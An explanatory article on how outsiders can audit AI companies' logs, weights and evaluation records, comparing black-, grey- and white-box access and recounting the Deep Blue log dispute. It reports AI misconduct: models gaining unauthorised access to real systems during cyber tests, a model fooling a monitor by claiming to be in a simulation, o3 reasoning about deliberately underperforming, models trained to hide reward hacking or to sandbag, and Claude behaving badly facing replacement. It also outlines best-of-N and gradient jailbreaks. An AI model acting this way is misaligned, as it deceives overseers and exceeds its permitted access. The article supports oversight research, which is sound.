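# Outside Scrutiny of Logs and Internals of Corporate AI Systems

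## What could an outsider examine, and who are the outsiders?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make public statements about them, such as that a model refuses to help with weapons, that it was safe to release according to a test, or that an accident had a particular cause. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. Their products run on large language models, programs that take in text (a prompt) and generate text in reply. These models can also work as agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Most of the evidence for or against the companies' statements is on computers that the companies control. Outside scrutiny means that someone outside the company examines that evidence. What outsiders can learn depends on which records exist, how deeply they can look, and what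 entitles them to look.

Suppose a company announces that its new model refused 98% of dangerous requests. Staff got this figure by running 1,000 prompts on topics such as poisons and hacking and counting the refusals. A sceptical outsider would want to know whether someone else running the test would get the same figure, whether the prompts resemble what dangerous people type, whether staff dropped runs that went badly, and whether the tested model is the one on sale.

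The announcement is too vague to check as worded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can be checked once it specifies the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. For the 98% figure, the announcement would have to state what counts as dangerous and as a refusal, which version of the model received which prompts and when, and whose files hold the results. Zhao's possible verdicts are supported, contradicted and undecidable, and a lost file can be enough to make a claim undecidable.

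### Logs

A log is a timed record, kept by a system or its operator, of what the system received, did and produced. The most familiar logs are of user conversations, which the company's servers record automatically and keep for a period set by the company's retention rules. When software connects to OpenAI's models directly, through an interface called an API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These can include prompts, replies and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious content. Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs. Business customers can also collect their own compliance logs, but OpenAI keeps those for 30 days too, so customers who want a longer record have to download them regularly.

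Anthropic's consumer service works on a different schedule. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation of the usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven, so it may hold a score for up to five years without the conversation it was based on.

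Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for most of the business customers who had arranged for none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, the attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times and needs only one version to get through. The 98% figure counts single requests, so it doesn't measure this risk. If each variation had an independent 2% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who sent 200 of them would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Real variations are not independent, so the true number would differ.

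An agent transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the material into inputs (instructions, tools, settings), execution (the loop of reasoning, actions and results) and outputs (the final answer and the grader's decision on it). The inputs come from the test's designer, the software around the model and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent received.

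Transcripts are also very long. Pilditch and Voudouris (2026), in *Transect*, describe transcripts that run to hundreds of pages and one evaluation that produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A company can therefore hold a record for months without anyone reading it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Members of Congress who wrote to the company said it did not begin reviewing its transcripts until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch, which Anthropic found in August while assembling files for the outside evaluator METR. That batch contained a further incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the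 search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

Monitoring alerts are the shortest logs. A monitor, usually another model or a classifier, reads activity and writes an alert when something looks wrong. The absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. When Anthropic tried some newer monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, one type missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation. An outsider who receives only the alerts has to rely on the monitor even when it is wrong.

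Someone can also alter a log or leave an event out of it. Engineers guard against alteration with hash chains, in which each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. Zhao points out that this protects only recorded events. To find an unrecorded event, an auditor needs a second record from a different source, such as a mail gateway's list of the emails that an agent sent. Anthropic says that a "tamper-proof log" records each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation. On Zhao's criteria, an outsider would need keys and a checkpoint held by another party to test whether that log's entries are intact, and an independent record to test whether any are missing.

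### Internals

A model's internals are its components and computations, as opposed to its outputs. The weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them, and the architecture is how the model combines them. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular prompt. Gradients measure how a small change to a weight or an input would change the result.

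The company stores the weights as files and can replace or retire them, and customers may not notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded providers sometimes swap in a weaker or quantised model (one with its weights stored at lower precision) without telling evaluators. Activations usually disappear once the reply is finished. OpenAI's service may cache some intermediate numbers in encrypted form for up to 24 hours to save work on repeated prompts. To study what happened inside a model during an old conversation, an investigator generally has to run the same weights on the saved text again.

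Anthropic's inquiry into its own incidents shows why an outsider might want to examine more than a model's written reasoning. In July the company said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It based this largely on the model's written reasoning. It later reread the transcripts more closely, re-ran the models from chosen points with altered evidence, and analysed activations. The company then withdrew its confident claim that this belief explained the attacks, though it called the activation evidence weak.

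### Evaluation records

An evaluation record contains the prompts, settings, transcripts and scores behind a reported test result. Whoever runs the test, either the company's own staff or an outside evaluator, produces the record and usually keeps it. For the 98%, it would include the 1,000 prompts, the safeguards switched on at the time, every reply, and the grader's decision on each. A grader might wrongly count a reply as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even if a recipe follows. Kirgis and colleagues want the grader's instructions and decisions in the log for this reason, and they cite a scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate of one Claude model's performance.

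Discarded runs are harder to spot. Suppose the model refused 950 of the 1,000 prompts and answered 50, but staff threw out 31 of the answers as technical errors. The remaining record shows 950 refusals in 969 runs, or 98%. Some of those 31 may have been real errors, such as connection timeouts. Without the discarded runs and the reasons for discarding them, nobody can tell whether the model refuses 95% of the prompts or 98%.

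### Levels of access

Researchers use terms from software testing to describe how deeply an outsider can look into an AI system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applied the terms black-, grey- and white-box access to AI audits and added a fourth, outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues, who propose an auditing scheme for the leading companies, set out all four in a table. Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. An auditor can have outside-the-box access with or without any of the others.

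| Access | What the outsider gets | What it adds on the 98% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | A repeat of the test, with the outsider's own prompts, on whatever model the company is serving |
| Grey-box | Also partial internal information, such as chain of thought, output probabilities or some activations | How narrowly the model refused, and sometimes its stated reasons |
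| White-box | Also full activations, weights and architecture | A comparison of the tested weights with those on sale, and a deeper search for prompts that defeat the refusals |
| Outside-the-box | Logs, training data, source code, documents and other material around the model | The original prompts, the discarded runs and the version history |

With black-box access, an outsider could send the model 200 dangerous prompts of their own. If the 98% refusal rate holds for these prompts, the model should answer about four of them, and rarely more than eight. If it answered thirty, the rate would not hold for these prompts. The company could still reply that its own prompts were more typical, and the outsider could not settle the question. The outsider also could not learn anything about dropped runs from this test.

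When a model runs on the company's servers, black-box tests may not examine the right version. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, but it is too generous in treating the results as faithful to how such a model behaves in practice. Brundage and colleagues list mid-evaluation updates among the usual obstacles, and outsiders have little means of detecting them. The version under test may also differ from the product by design. For example, Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with its released models, as is standard for such tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore stresses stable access to one fixed version, which lets others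 replicate a result and makes it harder for a company to publish only its best runs.

Grey-box access gives outsiders more detail about each refusal. Output probabilities can show whether a model was nearly certain to refuse or close to answering. The raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers, can reveal behaviour that a score does not show. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid seeming too capable.

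White-box access gives the best evidence of which model the company tested. An outsider can compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the model on sale, though someone must still show that the public service runs that file. White-box access does not show where the 1,000 prompts came from or what happened to the missing runs. Those answers are in the evaluation record and the logs, which an auditor could also use to compare the test prompts with dangerous requests from real users, and to match the version identifier in the test files against the one in the deployment log. An auditor with only documents must trust that they are complete and that the model still behaves as it did when they were written.

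The labels are not quite settled. Brundage and colleagues class chain of thought as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with black-box access sometimes see it too. The 2024 paper counts fine-tuning (further training of the model, here by the auditor) as white-box access, but the 2026 table lists custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* puts training data under white-box access, while its table puts it under outside-the-box access. A statement that an auditor had "white-box access" therefore does not fully specify what the auditor could examine or do, or for how long. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access, and cite two outside evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

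### Kinds of outsider

What an outsider can get at depends above all on where the access comes from.

**The contracted evaluator** has an agreement with the company. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators receive only black-box access through an API, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some agreements allow much more. For an initial eight weeks, for example, METR's contract to investigate Anthropic's incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. Government institutes that test models by agreement, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are also contracted evaluators. In the invented case, the company can refuse a contracted evaluator's request for the discarded runs.

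**The regulator** relies on law, so a company that refuses a request can face a penalty, but the law has to cover the right records. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events. These duties begin in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A regulator could hold a complete event log and still not know which runs the company left out of its 98%.

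**A party to a lawsuit** gets evidence through discovery, when each side can be made to hand material to the other. Someone who sued over harm from the model might obtain the test spreadsheet and the staff emails about what to exclude, which no API provides. OpenAI says in its public response to the New York Times' demands for data that it deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise, so they may be gone if a dispute begins later than that.

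**The independent researcher without a contract** uses the same product as any customer, under the same terms and usage limits. That access is enough to send the 200 prompts. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that outside audits have produced useful findings with black-box access alone, and argues that they can build momentum for more. Such audits are also easier to carry out in large numbers, since nobody has to negotiate for private information.

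**The reader of published material** sees what the company releases: system cards (the reports that accompany a new model), incident reports, and occasionally a raw record, such as the transcript Anthropic put online of the most serious incident. A reader can check whether the 98% is consistent with earlier figures, but can't check it against the runs. Even a detailed report may rest on a mistake that only insiders can find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety report in which Anthropic had to correct the previous one. Public office alone doesn't give a reader more access. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic about its incidents had asked for information without a legal order, and later complained that the company was unwilling to provide it.

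## What happened when companies refused a rematch or retired the system?

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov suspected that a person had chosen some of the machine's moves, and he asked for its logs. IBM owned the machine, held the logs and employed the people who could interpret them. Because IBM also sponsored the match, it was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial, as the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat point out in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. They don't doubt the officials' integrity, and they note that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

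### The disputed moves

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching possible continuations at about 200 million positions a second. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that had some 8,000 adjustable features, then picked the move that led to the best score it could force. Programmers measure search depth in ply, where one ply is a single move by one player. The program could not take into account anything deeper than it had searched.

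The first puzzle came at the end of game 1, which Kasparov won. On its 44th move, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, he attributed the move to superior intelligence. The page also gives a more mundane explanation, that a bug left the program unable to choose a move and it used a fail-safe. A log should show which explanation is right, because if the program had calculated far ahead, the log would contain a long line of expected play with a score, and a fallback move would have no such line.

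Kasparov's accusation was about game 2. Deep Blue had the better position and could have won material by sending its queen forward. Instead it moved a bishop to the square e4, which kept its advantage and left Kasparov with no counterplay. He said that only the best players in the world could find such a move. A few moves later, Deep Blue made a mistake that would have let him force a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the opponent can't escape. Kasparov missed the draw and resigned. When his team told him about it the next day, he could not understand how the same machine could play the bishop move and then allow the draw, and he suggested that a human had intervened.

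Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to anyone who wrote chess programs. Deep Blue normally spent three minutes on a move but spent about 15 on this one. It was going to play the queen move, but the score for that move fell as it searched further, because Kasparov would have got good play in return for the lost material. The bishop move kept the gains without that drawback. Deep Blue's search was deep enough to find all of this, but it stopped a few ply short of the draw.

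Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, described the episode slightly differently in a talk the following year. Price (1998), in *Deep Blue*, reports that when asked about the long delay, Hsu said the program had apparently gone into "panic mode", in which it takes extra time over a decision. In his version, the program chose a pawn capture over the queen move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists the pawn capture as move 36 and the bishop move as move 37. Both accounts could be right, since the queen move was possible on both turns. Anyone with a log of the time and leading candidate for each move could have quickly resolved the discrepancy.

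### What IBM released, and when

On Saturday May 10, after game 5, Kasparov demanded that the record of the computer's reasoning be sealed. Chandrasekaran (1997) reported in the Washington Post article *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* that IBM officials agreed that day to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. On Sunday night, after Deep Blue had won the match, the officials said they would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said that parts of the logs might eventually appear in scientific journals.

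IBM refused to show the logs on the night of the result but later released them, so the usual short account, in which it simply refused, is misleading. Later that month, Chabris wrote in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov had received the log of game 2 after the match, but that his spokesman found it lacked the information they needed. Kasparov wrote in the May 26 issue of *Time* that he still had not received the complete printouts. Both statements can be true if IBM handed over game 2 within days and kept back the rest. By October the chess programmer Amir Ban was discussing move 36 on a computer-chess forum, and IBM later published the match logs on its website. IBM's own history of the project, *Deep Blue*, does not mention the dispute over the logs.

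IBM had also declined to give Kasparov any of Deep Blue's practice games before the match. Hsu defended this with what he called the "laughingstock" rule, under which the team would refuse any request that would make Kasparov look ridiculous if he made it of a human challenger. Hsu reasoned that no title contender would hand over practice games. Price thought this the strangest argument in the talk. He told Hsu that having no games to study put Kasparov at a distinct disadvantage, since IBM's team had prepared Deep Blue's openings from Kasparov's own games. Hsu answered that Kasparov could look at the games of Deep Thought, an earlier machine. The practice games would certainly have been revealing, because in most of them a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, took back moves until he found a weakness, which the programmers then removed.

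### What the logs could prove

For each move, the logs recorded how deep the program had searched, the scores it had calculated and the line of play it predicted. A reader could check whether the program had initially scored the queen move highest, at what point that score fell, and whether the program rated its position as winning when it allowed the draw. If all this matched the programmers' explanation, Kasparov's suspicion would look weaker.

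The logs could not rule out cheating, however, because anyone at IBM who was willing to slip in a grandmaster's move could also have edited the file. Sealing a copy straight after each game would have left a forger much less time, but it would not have shown that the file was accurate when IBM's computer wrote it. Engineers now have better ways to authenticate a log (see "Can records be checked without revealing secrets?").

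The logs were also incomplete. Hsu told Price that they were fairly basic and that the team had no way to record what all the chess chips were doing. He did not know why the program had dropped the queen move at the last minute, and said he could not find out from the log. He would have had to use the terminal while the machine was calculating, which the match rules did not allow. Outsiders could also misread the logs. Ban seems to have concluded from the printouts that Deep Blue considered the pawn capture for less than a second. Hsu called this ridiculous, because the machine had been analysing the capture in parallel with the queen move all along, and the capture only reached the top of the list when the queen move fell.

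A rerun would have been a much stronger test. Someone independent could have loaded the program as it stood on the day of game 2, set up the position, allowed the same time and watched what it played. A single attempt would not have been enough. Robert Hyatt, another chess programmer, noted in the discussion under Price's report that the results of parallel programs can be impossible to reproduce exactly. The processors finish their work in a slightly different order each time, which can affect what the others search next. But if Deep Blue had chosen the bishop move in, say, 15 runs out of 20, that would have refuted Kasparov's argument that no machine could find it, while if it had never chosen the move, IBM would have had to explain the difference.

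The tester could also have changed the conditions. If Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation is right, Deep Blue would have gone back to the queen move when given only three minutes. Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*, as summarised in Harding's *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* (2003), offers a further explanation, that a new function made the program value rooks on closed files that it could open later. A tester could have switched that function off to see whether the style of game 2 disappeared. These tests would have required the version that played game 2, because IBM's team could alter the program between games.

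Chabris reports that almost all independent observers, and the match's appeals committee, thought the allegations were unfounded. They were very probably right. Kasparov's case depended on his idea of what computers could do, which came largely from commercial programs, and the programmers could explain both the good move and the bad one. But this conclusion relies on the programmers' explanation being plausible, since nobody outside IBM ever tested the machine.

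### Who refused to play again

Kasparov's rematch terms, which he also set out in *Time*, would have dealt with much of the problem of evidence. He wanted ten games over 20 days, with an organiser other than IBM. Before the rematch, he wanted the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative in the room. IBM refused. Keene (1997) reported in *Blue funk* in October that the company had retired Deep Blue from chess and assigned it to analysing financial, investment and medical data. A spokesperson compared the victory to climbing Everest and said it was time to move on.

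Later accounts disagree about what became of Deep Blue. According to IBM's history, it went to the Smithsonian museum in Washington, while Harding refers in passing to IBM's specialist hardware as "dismantled". Part of the confusion may arise because the machine combined two kinds of hardware. The team's technical paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), describes a general-purpose IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, connected to 480 custom chess chips. (Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, gave the figures as 32 and 512.) Only the supercomputer was useful for other work. IBM eventually gave one of the two cabinets to the Smithsonian and the other to the Computer History Museum in California.

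Little evidence supports the claim that IBM took Deep Blue apart immediately after the match, and there is no good evidence that IBM kept it running as a chess machine for years. It never played another public match, and no outsider got to run it. By August 2001, when the team finished its paper, two of the people who understood the machine, Hsu and Joseph Hoane, were working for other companies.

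The other dispute, over who declined to play, is easier to settle. IBM refused a rematch with Deep Blue in 1997, and Kasparov's side turned down a different offer about two years later. Hsu left IBM in October 1999 after buying the rights to the chess chip. In *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft*, Gasch (1999) reports hearing him seek private funding that month for a new machine, apparently a single-chip card for an ordinary PC, to be ready to play in 2001 or 2002. Hsu then wrote to Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams. He described the exchange in an open letter in January 2000, which *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) quotes at length. Williams ruled out a match for the world title and was noncommittal about any other. When Hsu asked whether he could assume that Kasparov had lost interest, Williams replied that "Gary does not want to be involved in any way."

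This is Hsu's account, and he conceded that Williams never gave him a clear yes or no. The offer was also for a machine Hsu had not yet built and a match with no sponsor. If Kasparov had accepted and lost, the result could have shown that machines were now stronger than he was, but not who chose the bishop move in 1997.

### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. DeepMind then retired it from competition and published 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself. Go players could study these games, but they couldn't set up a position and see what AlphaGo would play, and they depended on DeepMind for any account of its reasoning. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators much as the bishop move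 had astonished Kasparov. DeepMind's staff looked up the program's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move and reported that it was about one in 10,000, a figure nobody outside the company could check.

DeepMind published its methods in detail. Researchers at Facebook used them to build an open program, ELF OpenGo, and released its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could finally test a Go program in the same class as DeepMind's.

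DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. In December 2017 the company announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. DeepMind released ten of the games, all AlphaZero wins. Ten games chosen at random would probably have included about seven draws. Chess programmers, including one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had little memory for storing positions and no book of openings, and it had to spend exactly one minute on every move, although its programmers had put a lot of work into deciding when it should take longer.

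A year later DeepMind published a fuller paper in the journal *Science*. Stockfish now had more memory and could manage its own time, with three hours per game plus extra time for each move. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won further matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening book. DeepMind released some 200 games this time, along with an outline of the program's code. By the standard rating formula, AlphaZero was about 100 points ahead of Stockfish in the first match and about 50 ahead in the 1,000-game match. The critics had been right to care about the conditions, but they could not play AlphaZero themselves and had to wait for DeepMind to run the new match.

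Volunteers had meanwhile started Leela Chess Zero, an open re-creation of AlphaZero. They pooled their own computers to generate the training games and published the code and weights. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess championship run by another organisation. This was strong evidence that DeepMind's method worked, but it did not confirm the scores of the original matches, because Leela was a different network and DeepMind has never released AlphaZero's weights.

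OpenAI was more generous with OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions, OG, and OpenAI then let the public play against it online for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games and lost 42. Thousands of opponents with an incentive to find weaknesses are a far tougher test than one exhibition match, and some teams did find ways to win. However, they had only black-box access, and the games used 17 of the more than 100 characters in Dota 2. OpenAI retired the system after the four days, so players could not test strategies they thought of later.

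### Language models that nobody can run any more

The game-playing systems had few outside users, but researchers build studies on commercial language models, and those studies are hard to check once the company turns the model off. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a model for writing computer code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers who applied. Companies can also withdraw a model after an accident, as OpenAI did when it restricted the one behind the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

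The invented company in the previous section had a model that refused 98% of dangerous requests. Suppose outsiders repeat the test with their own prompts and get 90%, and the company then replaces the model. If both sides kept their transcripts, a third team can regrade every reply to find out whether the two sides disagreed about what counts as a refusal. But if the difference came from the prompts, the team would want to try new ones, which requires the old model. Testing the replacement would not help, because it may refuse more or less often. Models with public weights mostly avoid this problem, since researchers can keep their own copies.

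### What preserved weights add

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of any model it later uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that retiring a model restricts research on it. Anthropic also cited some users' attachment to particular models, the possibility that models' welfare matters, and tests in which Claude models behaved badly when facing replacement.

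An investigator who has the weights can test questions that nobody thought of when the model was in service. Suppose a transcript shows an agent deleting a customer's files. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the model would do this rarely or often. With the weights, the investigator could put the model in the same situation 1,000 times and count the deletions, then remove a misleading sentence from the instructions and count again. They could also examine the activations. Anthropic used both methods when investigating its own security incidents.

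Anthropic's promise covers only the weights, but a faithful rerun also needs the company's hidden instructions to the model, the tools it could use, the safety filters around it and settings such as how random its replies can be. Without these, an investigator may get different behaviour from the same model and not know why. Investigators therefore still need the logs to establish what happened and to reconstruct the original conditions.

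Anthropic's commitment does not give outsiders the right to use the preserved files. The company stores them and decides who may run them and for which experiments. An outsider could not confirm that a stored file was the one customers had used unless someone independent had recorded its fingerprint at the time. Museums have preserved much of Deep Blue's hardware, but this has not helped anyone replay game 2.

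Anthropic said in the same announcement that it was exploring ways to keep some models available to the public after retirement. It has done so with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers and, on request, through its API. Researchers can therefore keep prompting that model for as long as Anthropic runs it, but they would need a separate agreement with the company to examine its activations.

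## How much more can an auditor find with deeper access?

How much an auditor can find with black-box access depends partly on how many prompts they send. Suppose a model gives out a dangerous recipe in one of every 10,000 replies. If an auditor sends 10,000 random prompts, the chance of never seeing the recipe is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditor has to send about 30,000 prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts, like the invented company's, would miss it about nine times out of ten.

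An auditor who sends n random prompts and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so after 1,000 clean replies the rate could still be 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion replies a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies would occur 100,000 times. Outsiders may also be unable to send the roughly 30,000 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate that high, since, as Charnock and colleagues note, limits on customers' usage can keep evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

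Jones and colleagues learned more from a small test by measuring the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it did. Many prompts that seem harmless when tested have a small chance of producing a harmful reply, and the highest probabilities in a sample rise in a fairly regular way as the sample grows. The method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities (on a suitable scale) and extends it to larger samples. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

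Deeper access means this method takes much less computation. The researchers mostly used the model's output probabilities, which give the chance of a particular reply in a single pass. An auditor who sees only text would have to repeat a prompt about a million times to notice a one-in-a-million reply. However, the forecasts assume that real users' prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, so they would not reveal a failure that depends on a phrase missing from the test prompts.

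Averages are easier to estimate than rare events, but they can still take thousands of queries. Consider a model that decides which loan applications to approve. Its demographic parity gap is the difference, ignoring the sign, between its approval rates for two groups:

gap = |P(approve, given group A) − P(approve, given group B)|

If the true rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the gap is 0.10. An auditor who sends n applications from each group and compares the approval rates gets an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of

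√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.7/√n

With 50 applications per group, the standard error is about 0.10, as large as the gap itself, so the auditor could easily find no difference, or one of 0.20. With 5,000 per group, it is about 0.01, so ten times the precision takes 100 times the queries. Looking inside the model should not help much, because the gap is a difference in its outputs.

### The 2024 argument for deeper access

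At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had been given little more than black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that this was not enough. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the results. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and the difference matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. And a developer who knows what the auditors will ask can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

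According to the paper, auditors with white-box access could use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden reply, which is far more efficient than trying changes at random. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this technique. Researchers computed the attacks on open models, then found that the same text worked on the closed ones, so outsiders can sometimes make up for a lack of access by working on a similar model. Auditors could also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability returns, since safety training can suppress an ability without removing it.

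White-box access might also help an auditor show that a problem is absent, which is very hard to do with examples. A thousand even-handed replies, for instance, don't prove that a model won't pander to a user's politics in the next one. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative. But large models probably do represent such facts about their users, so this test would seldom provide that evidence.

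The paper's case for outside-the-box access was simpler. Researchers who could search widely used training datasets had found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and an auditor who knows what the company has already tested can concentrate on the gaps.

The paper argued about which techniques each kind of access makes possible, but did not measure how much more auditors find when they use them. Some of its evidence came from image models, where gradients work especially well. It acknowledged that text is harder to attack with gradients and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* pointed out that black-box methods work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access, and asked in which contexts auditors need more.

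*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reported little change in practice, but by then researchers had begun to test how much auditors gain from deeper access.

### Searching for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team limited to an API did not.

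This result favours deeper access, but it comes from a single model, and only one team worked through an API. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. If the training documents describe the hidden objective, a team might find it with a text search, without examining any activations.

Deeper access doesn't guarantee success. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes another game, in which human auditors tried to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. The auditors judged only one model in five correctly with prompts and internal probes, and two in five once they could also train the models.

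People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool before making up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

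With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was a black-box one that had another model write many varied texts for the target model to continue. Two similar tools raised it to 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that used activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the versions with the toughest training against confessing. One tool, which altered the target model's activations to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

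The white-box tools performed poorly partly because of how the agent used them. Some versions of the model cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the tests they were given. Inside one such model, a tool found activity related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With one black-box tool, the agent had to write its own text for the model to continue, and in two thirds of the runs it never did. The tool became useful only when the researchers automated this step. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might get more out of both kinds of tool.

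This doesn't prove that ordinary access to companies' products is enough. One of the successful black-box tools makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes as non-standard access. If a rule entitled auditors to black-box access but let companies define it, the rule might not cover the most effective tools in the experiment.

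The behaviours were also artificial, produced by narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training leaves traces that may make a model easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour arose by accident. A company's model might therefore be harder to audit than these results suggest, whatever tools the auditor has.

### Trading access for data and compute

Auditing games compare a few packages of tools. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, studied how access works together with two other things an auditor needs, data (the number of queries) and compute. Their paper, dated November 25, 2026, describes a general method and applies it to three tasks.

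The auditor in each task is a small neural network called a probe. The researchers choose something for it to measure and a way to score its performance. They assemble many examples for which they know the right answer, train a probe with a fixed amount of access, data and compute, and score it on examples it has not seen. They repeat this for every combination of the three resources. The lowest level of access is the model's final answer. The next level adds the numbers behind that answer, such as output probabilities. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its calculation, starting nearest the output and working back towards the input. The researchers measure compute by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

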